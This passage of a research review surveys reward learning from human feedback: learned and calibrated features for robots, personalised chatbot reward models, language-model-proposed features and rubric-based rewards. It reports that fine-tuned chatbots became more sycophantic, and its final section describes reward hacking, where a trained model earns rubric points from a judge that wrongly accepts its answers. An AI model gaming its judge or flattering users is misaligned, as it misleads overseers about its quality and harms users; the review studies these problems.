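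Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, found more evidence of this with real people. They taught networks to represent a small robot's screen animations, sounds and head movements, and used these representations to predict how 42 people ranked such behaviours. A random network tied for the best accuracy on head movements but did much worse on animations and sounds. It was also nearly useless for animations when the reward had to be linear, so its success partly depended on the flexible network that predicted reward from its output.

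### Similarity judgments from real people

In SIRL's user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions about the simulated arm, and the researchers trained one representation on all 1,000 answers. Each person then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should stay above, and made 100 comparisons based on it. The researchers used 70 of these to train a reward and the other 30 to test it.

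SIRL's representation had roughly half the feature-prediction error of a random one (p < 0.0001). It also gave better preference accuracy (p = 0.025), and did about as well for people whose similarity answers it wasn't trained on (p = 0.043). This suggests that one group of people can teach features that others use. But the effect was much smaller than in simulation, and most participants had technical backgrounds.

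Some participants found the view of the arm misleading because two motions could look alike from one angle and different from another. Others struggled to balance the two features when both changed. SIRL did slightly better for the six people whose scenarios involved both features. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the representation had mixed the two.

Bobu and colleagues told participants that the relevant features were distance from the table and distance from the laptop, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions reveal unknown features. They say that they almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. They also didn't test multi-task training with these participants. They compared against the random network because it had been the best realistic baseline in simulation.

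Dennler and colleagues dealt with the first problem by getting their triplets from what people did while customising a robot. They asked 25 people to design signals for it, such as one to show that it had found a lost item. Participants browsed up to a hundred behaviours at a time and tried out the ones that looked interesting. Each triplet contained two behaviours that a participant had tried and one they had ignored, or one tried and two ignored. The triplet loss was the same as SIRL's, but nobody told participants which features mattered.

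The researchers tested the resulting features on the rankings of the 42 new people, using linear rewards and five representation sizes for each kind of signal. A method that used these triplets did best in 13 of the 15 cases, and in most of those it also used an autoencoder's reconstruction loss. This is good evidence that people's choices can supply useful features without anyone naming them. But trying a behaviour shows only that it attracted attention, and people already familiar with a robot may explore less. The study also had no multi-task baseline.

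### When a feature matters only sometimes

Even a complete list of features can be hard to use if their importance changes. A robot can pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one, so no single weight on distance from the stove is right in both situations. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, separate this effect of context from the person's general priorities, such as how much she values safety over speed. They replace each feature φᵢ with a calibrated feature φ′ᵢ, which also depends on the rest of the state:

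r(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ · φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s).

The calibrated features describe when each concern applies, and the weights describe how much that concern matters relative to the others. The table shows the calibrated stove feature that the researchers gave their simulated people, with distance scaled from 0 to 1. A feature value of 1 means the robot fully respects the need for distance.

| Distance from stove | Stove off | Half heat | Full heat |
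|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To learn this function, the robot shows the person two states and asks which one better respects the distance from the stove. She can also answer that the states are equal, as she would for any two distances with the stove off. A small network learns φ′ from these answers with the same kind of loss that FERL uses for feature traces, and the "equal" answers teach it that a feature sometimes doesn't matter. The person then answers ordinary comparisons between states, which the robot uses to fit the weights.

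### Calibrated features against multi-task training

The researchers tested this on a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features, and its context was the stove's heat and one property of the object (the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness). The multi-task baselines had 10, 25 or 50 heads. Every method received 100 answers for learning its representation in the experiment where context affected one feature, and 300 in the experiment where it affected all three. The table shows how accurately new rewards predicted held-out choices after five further comparisons. The one-feature columns are averages over the three features.

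| Object | One feature: calibrated | One feature: best multi-task | All features: calibrated | All features: best multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.0% | 66.0% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Cup | 77.5% | 66.8% | 80.7% | 71.4% |
| Utensil | 82.8% | 72.2% | 79.3% | 75.4% |

The largest gain in any case was 14.9 percentage points. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that their method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy. That reduction applies only to the second stage, after all the methods have used the same number of answers to learn a representation. If the first stage takes 100 answers and each new reward then takes five comparisons instead of 50, the total for one reward falls from 150 to 105, a 30% reduction. For ten rewards, it falls from 600 to 150. The method is therefore most useful when many rewards share the same calibrated features.

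Calibrated features also started with much more information than the multi-task networks. The method was given correct formulas for the uncalibrated features. In the one-feature experiment, the researchers also specified which feature depended on context, so the other two were already exact. The multi-task networks had to learn what depended on context from overall preferences. The true rewards were weighted sums of the three calibrated features, so the second stage had only three weights to learn, and five comparisons can narrow those down considerably. These advantages are fair if a designer has a good feature list, but the experiment doesn't show how to get one.

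The baselines also had very little data. With 100 answers, each head received four comparisons in the version with 25 heads and two in the version with 50. With 300 answers, the version with 25 heads became one of the strongest baselines, and the gap between multi-task training and calibrated features narrowed for all three objects. Two likely reasons are that each head had more data and that the method using calibrated features now had to divide its questions among three features.

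The method made some mistakes even in simulation. For example, it didn't fully learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The simulated stove was off only when its heat was exactly 0, and the training states had random heat values between 0 and 1, which are almost never exactly 0. Questions about a feature can therefore miss an important context, just as a collection of tasks can.

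### Teaching a personal rule

Twelve people tried the method. They taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each feature, which was expected to take eight to ten minutes. They then judged four versions of the feature without knowing which was which.

| Answers used | Average rating (4 to 28) | Average rank (1 is best) |
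|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

Every trained version scored significantly higher than the original feature, and versions trained on 50 answers scored significantly higher than those trained on 25. Fifty answers seem to give most of the benefit. The researchers told participants which feature to teach and which part of the context to consider, and participants judged pictures of the learned feature rather than a robot acting on it. The study again had no multi-task baseline.

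The rules varied more than that guidance might suggest. Seven people wanted the robot to keep farther away as the stove got hotter, and gave little further detail. Another wanted a fixed zone around the stove, and one made an exception when the robot was holding a spatula. A shared starting point might therefore save some questions, but many people would need to adjust it.

### Learning from camera images

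SIRL and calibrated features both used positions, angles and other measured quantities. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to video, starting from a vision network already trained on ordinary photographs. A simulated person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst. Training adjusts the network so that it places the best video closer to the second-best than to the worst. Unlike in SIRL, videos count as similar when the person likes the behaviour in them about equally, so the representation is specific to her preferences.

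The method compares two videos by matching their frames so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. The robot earns more reward the more closely its video matches one of ten expert demonstrations. In a simulated task where the person wanted an arm to push two objects together rather than one at a time, 150 rankings led to a success rate of about 70%, roughly the same as with the true reward. With 25 rankings, the success rate was about 45%. An ordinary reward model trained on 150 rankings reached about 10%, as did rewards that used the same frame matching with other vision networks.

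The representation clearly helped, since those other networks also had the demonstrations. The advantage over the ordinary reward model is harder to interpret because that model had no demonstrations. The ordinary model also improved with 300 rankings, and it was competitive in a simpler simulation.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) then used a real robot arm in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. For each task, a person ranked 20 sets of behaviours, and the learned reward generated 200 more rankings for training the robot. The table shows the share of 15 trials in which the trained robot behaved as the person wanted.

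| Training | Cup | Fork | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Their method, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary reward model, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The claim of a fivefold saving comes from comparing 20 rankings with 100. The claim seems fair for the cup and the chips, but less so for the fork. With 15 trials per task, small differences mean little. These experiments do show better behaviour. The accuracy tests for SIRL and calibrated features can't show that, because rewards with high test accuracy can still produce bad policies, as Tien and colleagues found. But neither video study compared its method with training on many tasks.

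### Does this carry over to large datasets?

All the direct comparisons with multi-task training were run in simulation and used at most 1,000 answers to learn the representation. At that scale, models learned more from answers about similarity or single features than from the same number of overall preferences. This is useful for a robot that has to learn from a few people in one home.

This result is weak evidence about training on a much larger scale. Liang and colleagues trained their reward model on over a million recordings, and it didn't have to divide a few hundred answers among its tasks. Its comparisons also needed no additional human labelling, whereas a person has to answer every similarity question. Counting each answer as equal therefore ignores a large difference in human effort.

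However, that model's labels reflect only progress on a task, not personal preferences. A fair test would start both approaches from the same large vision-language model and give each the same amount of human time. It would then check how the robot behaves when people disagree about how to do a task, as well as whether it completes the task.

The approaches could also be combined, though how best to do so is still an open question. Bobu and colleagues suggest using similarity questions to fine-tune a representation that a network has already learned without human labels. A large model could supply many candidate features, and a few hundred answers could help show which of them people use.

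## Can features shared across many people capture one person's preferences?

Reward models for chatbots usually pool the choices of all their raters, which works badly when the raters disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question with two possible answers, where 51% of people prefer the first and 49% the second. If a chatbot always gives the first answer, 49% of people are disappointed every time. If it gives each answer as often as people prefer it, everyone is disappointed about half the time. A chatbot that adapted its answer to each user could do better than either.

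Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more comparisons than most people would answer. Barreto and colleagues therefore use a shared representation with a separate head for each person, as multi-task reward learning does for each task.

### Shared features, personal weights

In their reward-feature model, the reward that person h gives to answer y to prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y).

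Here φ is a language model whose final layer outputs d numbers, and w_h is that person's list of d weights. The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices from differences in this reward.

Training fits φ and every rater's weights together. The only extra information it needs is an anonymous label showing which comparisons came from the same rater.

A new person then compares a few pairs of answers. With φ frozen, each pair gives d known differences between the answers' features, so finding w_h is ordinary logistic regression. This problem is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Nobody has to explain their choices at any stage.

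### More raters or more answers from each?

A model can fit its raters well and still be wrong about everyone else. Let L_S be the model's average loss on the training comparisons and L_D its expected loss over the whole population of users, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If m raters drawn at random from that population each answer n comparisons, then for any one fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

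|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18gm·(V_within/n + V_between) ) ],

where g = ln(2/δ). V_within measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person. V_between measures how much the average loss differs between people.

Collecting more comparisons from each rater (increasing n) shrinks only the V_within term, so the bound never falls below a minimum that depends on V_between and the number of raters, m. Adding raters shrinks the whole bound toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m, even if each rater answers only one comparison.

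Suppose a developer can pay for 6,000 comparisons, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The last row of the table does not apply this budget limit.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.062 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 60 | Unlimited | 0.061 |

With the same 60 people, collecting unlimited answers from each would barely improve on collecting 100. Using ten times as many raters cuts the bound by three quarters at no extra cost.

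Asking each person a single question is best under the formula only when the model is chosen in advance. When φ and the weights still have to be learned, almost any φ would fit one comparison per rater perfectly, because each rater's weights have to explain only one choice. A second bound in the paper covers trained models and includes a term for how many different models the learner could have picked. In the paper's most general estimate, this term grows with the number of people in the population.

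When the SIRL experiments spread a fixed number of questions over 50 simulated people instead of ten, each person answered too few to give a good estimate of their weights. A sensible plan is to ask each rater enough questions to estimate their weights, and to use the remaining questions for new raters.

### Five hundred simulated people

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with pairs of answers. They defined 13 features of a text, including its length, its share of adverbs, how often neighbouring words alliterate, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person either likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 8,192 possible people. A simulated person always picks the answer with the higher total score.

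In the main set-up, each person had a 70% chance of liking any given feature. The model learned 32 features from the choices of 60 raters, without access to the original 13. The table shows how well it predicted the choices of 500 new people.

| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled choices scored 62.6%, so personal weights fitted to five or fewer comparisons did worse than no personalisation. Accuracy also rose with the number of raters, but each rater still made about the same number of comparisons, so the total amount of data rose too. The experiment doesn't test how best to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters.

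The researchers also tried to personalise the ordinary model by freezing its features and fitting new final weights to ten comparisons from each new person. This scored 62.9%, practically the same as without personalisation, probably because opposite tastes cancel out when choices are pooled. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, length doesn't help to predict the pooled choices, so training doesn't push the model to represent it. However, the ordinary model had 1,024 features, and ten comparisons can't determine 1,024 weights, which may explain part of the gap.

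The conditions favoured the reward-feature model. The simulated raters' rewards are weighted sums of hand-made features, and the model also assumes that rewards are weighted sums. The simulated raters never make mistakes. Training used 192,000 labels from 60 raters, about 3,200 each, far more than most real raters supply.

A second test used reward models in place of people, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on a dataset called PersonalLLM. These models had learned from real human choices, so no list of hand-made features defined their preferences. The researchers held out each reward model in turn, trained on the others, and then used 50 comparisons to adapt to the held-out one. The reward-feature model matched or beat both the ordinary model and its refitted version in most cases. The researchers used only comparisons on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the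 results don't cover choices on which the models largely agreed.

Each of those reward models reflects the average taste of many people. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that their method's advantage would be larger with real individuals, whose tastes differ more.

### Two close relatives

Two other groups developed nearly the same model at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds shared features on top of a frozen, pre-trained reward model. The name stands for low-rank reward modelling. If people's tastes overlap, a few shared features are enough to reproduce the enormous table of every person's reward for every answer.

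In LoRe, a person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. This makes it harder to represent opposite tastes. If the only feature is length, the model has to treat everyone as preferring long answers. Representing people who prefer short ones requires a second feature, the negative of length.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) allow negative weights and focus on making the fitting reliable. They arrange people's choices in a table of people by answer pairs, then start training from a singular value decomposition of the table, which finds the main patterns of disagreement. They ask each new person to make the comparison whose outcome is most uncertain given that person's earlier choices. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

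The decomposition needs judgments of the same pairs from several people, which most datasets lack. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate users for much of their work.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises both methods for estimating each person's weights separately and as a single point estimate. When a person has given few answers, it would be safer to start from what is typical of other people and track the estimate's uncertainty. Shenfeld and colleagues use uncertainty to choose questions, but their final reward doesn't reflect it.

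### Tests with real people

The most impressive result for real people came from LoRe on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. Bose and colleagues reported that, with about four comparisons per person, LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy for people who were not in the training data, compared with 61.0% for a pooled model.

That figure is not reliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the pre-trained reward model that LoRe builds on. They report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's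 authors, that the bug affected the published numbers.

In a small study by Shenfeld and colleagues, 28 volunteers each chose between two answers to 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set each volunteer's weights on the shared features. For the other 15, volunteers chose between a plain answer from GPT-4o and one adapted to their weights. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%), although the shared features came entirely from simulated users.

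This shows that the adapted answers were better than GPT-4o's usual ones, but not that adapting them to each person was necessary. If most of the volunteers liked more concise answers, the same adjustment for everyone could have worked just as well.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was a generic model, one received a description of the user in its prompt, one was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, and one was fine-tuned on the ratings with a learned code for each person. That code is a weighted sum of components shared by all users, as in the reward-feature model, but it feeds directly into the chatbot rather than into a separate reward model.

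People preferred both fine-tuned chatbots to the other two, but the personal version was only slightly better than the pooled one. Tastes can change in two years, and the participants originally had only about five conversations each, so personalization might help more with newer or richer data. Still, most of the improvement came from learning what a diverse group of people wanted.

Fine-tuning also made the chatbots more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People favor these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits may do harm over time. A reward fitted perfectly to someone's choices would be higher for responses that show them.

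The same study tested how well simulated users stand in for real ones. GPT-4o, simulating each participant, ranked the four chatbots correctly overall, but it predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. Because personalisation depends on predicting individual judgments, this considerably weakens the evidence from simulated users.

Other people are not much safer as judges of one person's preferences. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), even trained annotators agreed only moderately on how well an answer suited a given user. The scores of reward models trained on their ratings correlated with those ratings at about 0.3. The paper concludes that, ideally, the person an answer is meant for should judge it.

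### Separating shared from personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to measure how much the personal part contributes. They split each person's weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

The shared part w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is how far person u departs from it. Both may be negative. Training penalises large values of each part separately. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves a single reward for the whole population, and any loss of accuracy measures how much the personal part contributed.

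They applied this to 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of chatbot preferences from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. Setting the personal part, δ_u, to zero for everyone changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal part didn't help people with at least 250 comparisons either, and removing the penalty on δ_u made no difference. They also found no reliable benefit on PRISM.

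They also trained on 140 of the 200 people and adapted to the other 60. The pre-trained reward model scored 63.8% on these new people.

| Comparisons from the new person | Shared part only | With a personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

PRISM-X shows much the same pattern. Data from a varied group improved predictions for everyone, including people outside the group, but fitting to the individual gave no further improvement.

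To test whether the method could detect personal preferences, the researchers simulated 60 people with conflicting tastes. Individual rewards predicted 91% of these people's choices, while a single shared reward predicted only 52%. When the researchers planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

The method works on a frozen embedding, the list of numbers that a standard reward model computes for each answer. The planted preferences in these checks were directions in that same embedding, so the checks show only that the method finds personal preferences that the embedding represents. The embedding may not represent the things on which real people disagree, and Barreto and colleagues' failed attempt to personalise an ordinary reward model gives some reason to doubt that it does.

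A better test would train the whole network on Community Alignment with each rater identified. Kirk and colleagues updated their whole language model and still found only a marginal gain, so the frozen embedding is probably not the full explanation. Eldagla and colleagues do not conclude that people lack individual preferences, since their method could have missed preferences that are weaker or encoded differently.

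### One reward for each group

A developer can learn a reward for each of a few groups of people, instead of one for everybody or one for each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* takes this approach for practical reasons. In the United States, for example, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation, and nobody could do that separately for thousands of personalised versions.

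The method starts with the encoder that it trained on everyone's unlabelled motions. On top of it sit K decoders, small networks that each turn the shared features into a reward. The developer chooses K. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each user to the decoder that best explains their labels.
2. Retrain each decoder on the labels of its own users, while giving everyone else's labels a small weight.

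The small weight keeps a decoder from overfitting when its group has only a few members. Once the groups stop changing, the developer trains one policy for each.

The researchers tested this on four simulated walking or running robots. Thirty scripted users each marked 50 or 100 short motions as good or bad. With three or five groups and error-free labels, the resulting policies served both the average user and the worst-off 30% better than a single pooled policy or 30 individual ones. The advantage largely remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

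The encoder and the small weight both helped the worst-served people most. On one two-legged robot, the worst-served 30% averaged a score of 0.48 with the full method and 0.19 without either component.

These results come from the behaviour of trained policies, which is stronger evidence than accuracy on held-out comparisons. But the scripted users' preferences depend on only three hand-made descriptors, including steady posture and energy efficiency, and none of the users dislikes any of the three. Real people may want opposite things, and the researchers have not tested the method with them or on a physical robot yet.

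### Whose preferences do the shared features miss?

The bound on the number of raters assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people who will use the model. If 1% of users rely on screen readers and want answers without tables, a random group of 60 raters has a 55% chance of including none of them. With 600 raters, the chance is 0.2%.

The diversity condition from multi-task learning also applies to people. If none of the raters cares about tables, φ may not represent tables, and then a screen-reader user can't express a preference about them, no matter how many comparisons the user answers.

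One such rater among 60 may not be enough either, because a model with few features will use them for whatever divides most of its raters. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this kind of model on PRISM with partly simulated labels and found little benefit from more than six features. But they measured average performance, which would barely change if the model failed completely for 1% of users.

When raters are too similar, φ can also combine separate traits into one feature. If every rater who likes formal language also likes long answers, the model may be unable to represent a new user's preference for short, formal ones.

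Both problems could easily arise with real datasets. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a later study of personalised reward models, uses the same two sources of real preferences as LoRe. One is a set of Reddit summaries judged by 40 workers. The researchers hold out half of these workers for testing, so they learn the features from only 20 people. The other is PRISM, which has 1,287 usable participants but an average of six conversations each. PRISM is unusually diverse, but Kirk and colleagues note that it leans towards White, Western and English-speaking people. Recruiting more raters in the same way would not correct this skew, because the floor in the bound disappears only if the new raters come from the population the model will serve.

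Barreto and colleagues tested a mismatch between raters and users by drawing the two groups from different distributions. Accuracy fell for their model and fell much more for the pooled one. But both groups had opinions about the same 13 features and differed only in how many people liked each one. The test therefore covers a lopsided sample of raters, but not a user who cares about something that no rater does.

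Barreto and colleagues point out that designers can add their own features to the ones the reward-feature model learns, for instance to measure safety or factuality. A feature that counts the tables in an answer would be easy to add, but someone would first have to know that tables matter.

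## Can language models supply the features?

Language models have learned about people's concerns from an enormous amount of text. A model might suggest avoiding tables in an answer for a screen-reader user even if no rater had mentioned it. In robotics, researchers use language models to pick out or propose the parts of a scene that matter. In chatbot training, one language model writes criteria for a good answer and another checks whether an answer meets them.

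### Choosing what a robot should attend to

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) starts from a one-sentence description of a task, such as picking up something to drink water out of. For each candidate object type and colour, GPT-4 answers yes or no to whether it is relevant to the task, and the software blanks out everything else in the camera image. The robot then imitates demonstrations without using a reward model, but a reward model would need the same selection of features.

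The simulator had 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. Eighteen people chose the relevant features by hand for comparison with GPT-4. Robots trained on GPT-4's choices did about as well as robots trained on people's choices, and needed fewer demonstrations than robots that imitated from full images. Using GPT-4 also took far less of people's time than choosing by hand (p < 0.001). Three of the researchers had decided which objects counted as correct, so the experiment tests how well GPT-4's choices match the usual meanings of words, not what a particular person wants.

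People also leave things out of their descriptions. Someone who asks a robot to throw away a can may also want it to avoid any electronics on the floor. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for pairs of demonstrations that differ in ways the instruction doesn't explain. GPT-4 suggests preferences that would explain the difference and assigns each a probability. If the entropy of these probabilities is below 1, the robot adopts the most likely preference. Otherwise, it asks the person. With natural logarithms, two preferences at 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33, so the robot would adopt the first. Five equally likely preferences have an entropy of 1.61, so it would ask.

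In one test, a four-legged robot learned from demonstrations of walking straight past a shirt on the floor but going around a drill. It then avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in the demonstrations. In nine simulated scenarios, the method tended to do better than language-guided abstraction alone, but its advantage over the alternatives was significant in only four scenarios. Twelve people found that stating a preference in a sentence took much less effort than correcting a list of features, and robots did better with those sentences than when people weren't asked.

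### Naming a missing feature

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use a language model to extend the feature list of a reward. Their method, ALGAE, repeats three steps:

1. Fit weights to the current features with maximum-entropy IRL, and plan the best path.
2. Show GPT-4o this path and the demonstrated one, and ask for one new feature that explains the difference.
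3. Have GPT-4o write code to compute the feature, and add it to the list.

Ratliff and colleagues also built features from the gap between planned and demonstrated paths, but theirs were unnamed classifier outputs. The table shows a simulated arm's scores with objects in new places, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | GPT-4o lists all features at once | GPT-4o also sets the weights | Reward learned from raw state |
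|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Uprightness of cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance from person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

ALGAE was far better for the laptop but had little or no advantage for the person. When GPT-4o had no demonstration to explain, it tended to list many irrelevant features, which gave the learner more ways to go wrong.

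The task was also easier than noticing an unknown concern in a real home. The prompt listed only a laptop, a person and a tabletop, and it mentioned that the cup was fragile and might slip. ALGAE stopped adding features when the planned path matched the demonstration on the true features, which a real robot doesn't have. If the owner were steering around her cat, GPT-4o could write a feature for the cat only if the robot recorded the cat's position.

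### Using words to rule features out

Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" while demonstrating also implies that most other things don't matter. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, ask GPT-4o which of the 19 numbers in a robot's state are relevant to such an instruction. Let mⱼ be 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Training then minimises

L_IRL + λ · Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|,

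where L_IRL is the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations. The second term penalises a reward that changes when an irrelevant number changes.

The penalty only discourages the learner from using the numbers GPT-4o judged irrelevant, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong judgment. If the method instead set those numbers to zero and GPT-4o had wrongly ruled out the laptop's position, the learner could never recover it. Merker and colleagues leave similar room for correction by using a prior that holds a feature's weight closer to zero when a language model gives a higher probability that the feature is irrelevant.

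With clear instructions, GPT-4o found all the relevant numbers, but about 21% of the numbers it marked as relevant were not. With vague instructions, such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and 47% of those it marked were irrelevant. GPT-5 clarified vague instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path and filling in what was missing. It did this correctly in 76% of cases. With the clarified instructions, the share of marked numbers that were irrelevant fell to about 30%, but the share of relevant numbers missed rose slightly, to 12%.

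An ordinary reward model that received the same instructions needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. On a real robot arm, Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of recorded paths. The gap between the chosen path and the best one was 45% smaller with GPT-4o's selections than with the ordinary model, and 59% smaller with correct selections. Imperfect selections were therefore still useful, though the two people who gave the demonstrations were experts following assigned preferences.

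### A rubric is a feature list in words

A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging an answer. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward for answer y to question x is

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. This is the linear reward w·φ divided by the total weight. The features are yes-or-no statements, and a language model, the judge, measures them by reading the answer. The designer or another language model usually sets the weights, so nothing has to be inferred from people's choices.

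Suppose someone asks what to do after spilling coffee on a laptop, and a rubric for grading the answers has three criteria. A short answer begins by telling the user to cut the power and let the laptop dry. A long answer covers everything, but doesn't mention the power until its ninth paragraph.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to switch off and unplug the laptop | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
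| Says to let it dry before switching it on | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to clean off sticky residue | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Rubric score** | | **0.85** | **1.00** |
| Not in the rubric: puts the urgent step first | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| **Score with this quality included** | | **0.90** | **0.67** |

The rubric scores the long answer higher, but the short one would serve the user better. Training a chatbot on this rubric therefore risks making it worse on the features the rubric omits, an effect that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in their model.

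### From fixed attributes to extracted criteria

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how rubrics developed. Some early methods scored answers on a few broad attributes, each with its own graded scale. Rule-based rewards, introduced in 2024, used narrow yes-or-no statements instead. In 2025, researchers began to train chatbots on a separate rubric for each question.

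Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for every question, usually with access to a reference answer, and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They then trained a small language model on these criteria. The table shows the small model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote criteria for.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
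|---|---|
| Judge gives one overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge gives one overall mark, using a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Much of the benefit comes from the reference answer, which shows the rubric writer what an expert would include. The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. In a separate comparison, using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%.

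These criteria don't transfer well to other questions. In an experiment, a single list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than a list written for each question. Chen and colleagues also describe a proof that for any fixed list there is some true reward that the list doesn't predict at all. The proof alone is weak evidence about typical cases, since one can always imagine a person who cares only about something unrelated to the list. The experiment is better evidence for writing new criteria for each question. But if a language model writes them, they depend each time on its judgment about what matters.

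Other researchers draw criteria from people's choices. *OpenRubrics* (2025) generates criteria by contrasting preferred and rejected answers, and separates explicit requirements in the question from broader principles such as sound reasoning. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) extracts criteria from individual pairs and compresses them into a small core set that can apply to many questions. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar approach to generating images and other media, with five candidate rubrics for each pair.

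These methods check whether a judge using the criteria would make the same choice as the person. *CDRRM* (2026) applies this check to criteria based on specific differences between the two answers, partly to keep out criteria that reflect only the language model's assumptions. The check removes criteria that contradict people's choices, but a spurious criterion, such as one that rewards length, can still pass if it predicts those choices.

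Bad criteria can be worse than none. In a test reported by Chen and colleagues, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better answer from 55.6% to 42.9%. *C2* (2026) also found that a reward model did worse with rubrics it had written itself. The paper's remedy was to train models on both helpful and misleading rubrics. With this training, an 8-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 78.5%, matching a standard reward model that used rubrics from a model four times its size.

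### When models exploit the judge

A chatbot can earn a higher rubric score by improving its answers or by giving answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by having three stronger language models check the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share, by weight, that all three checkers rejected.

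| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
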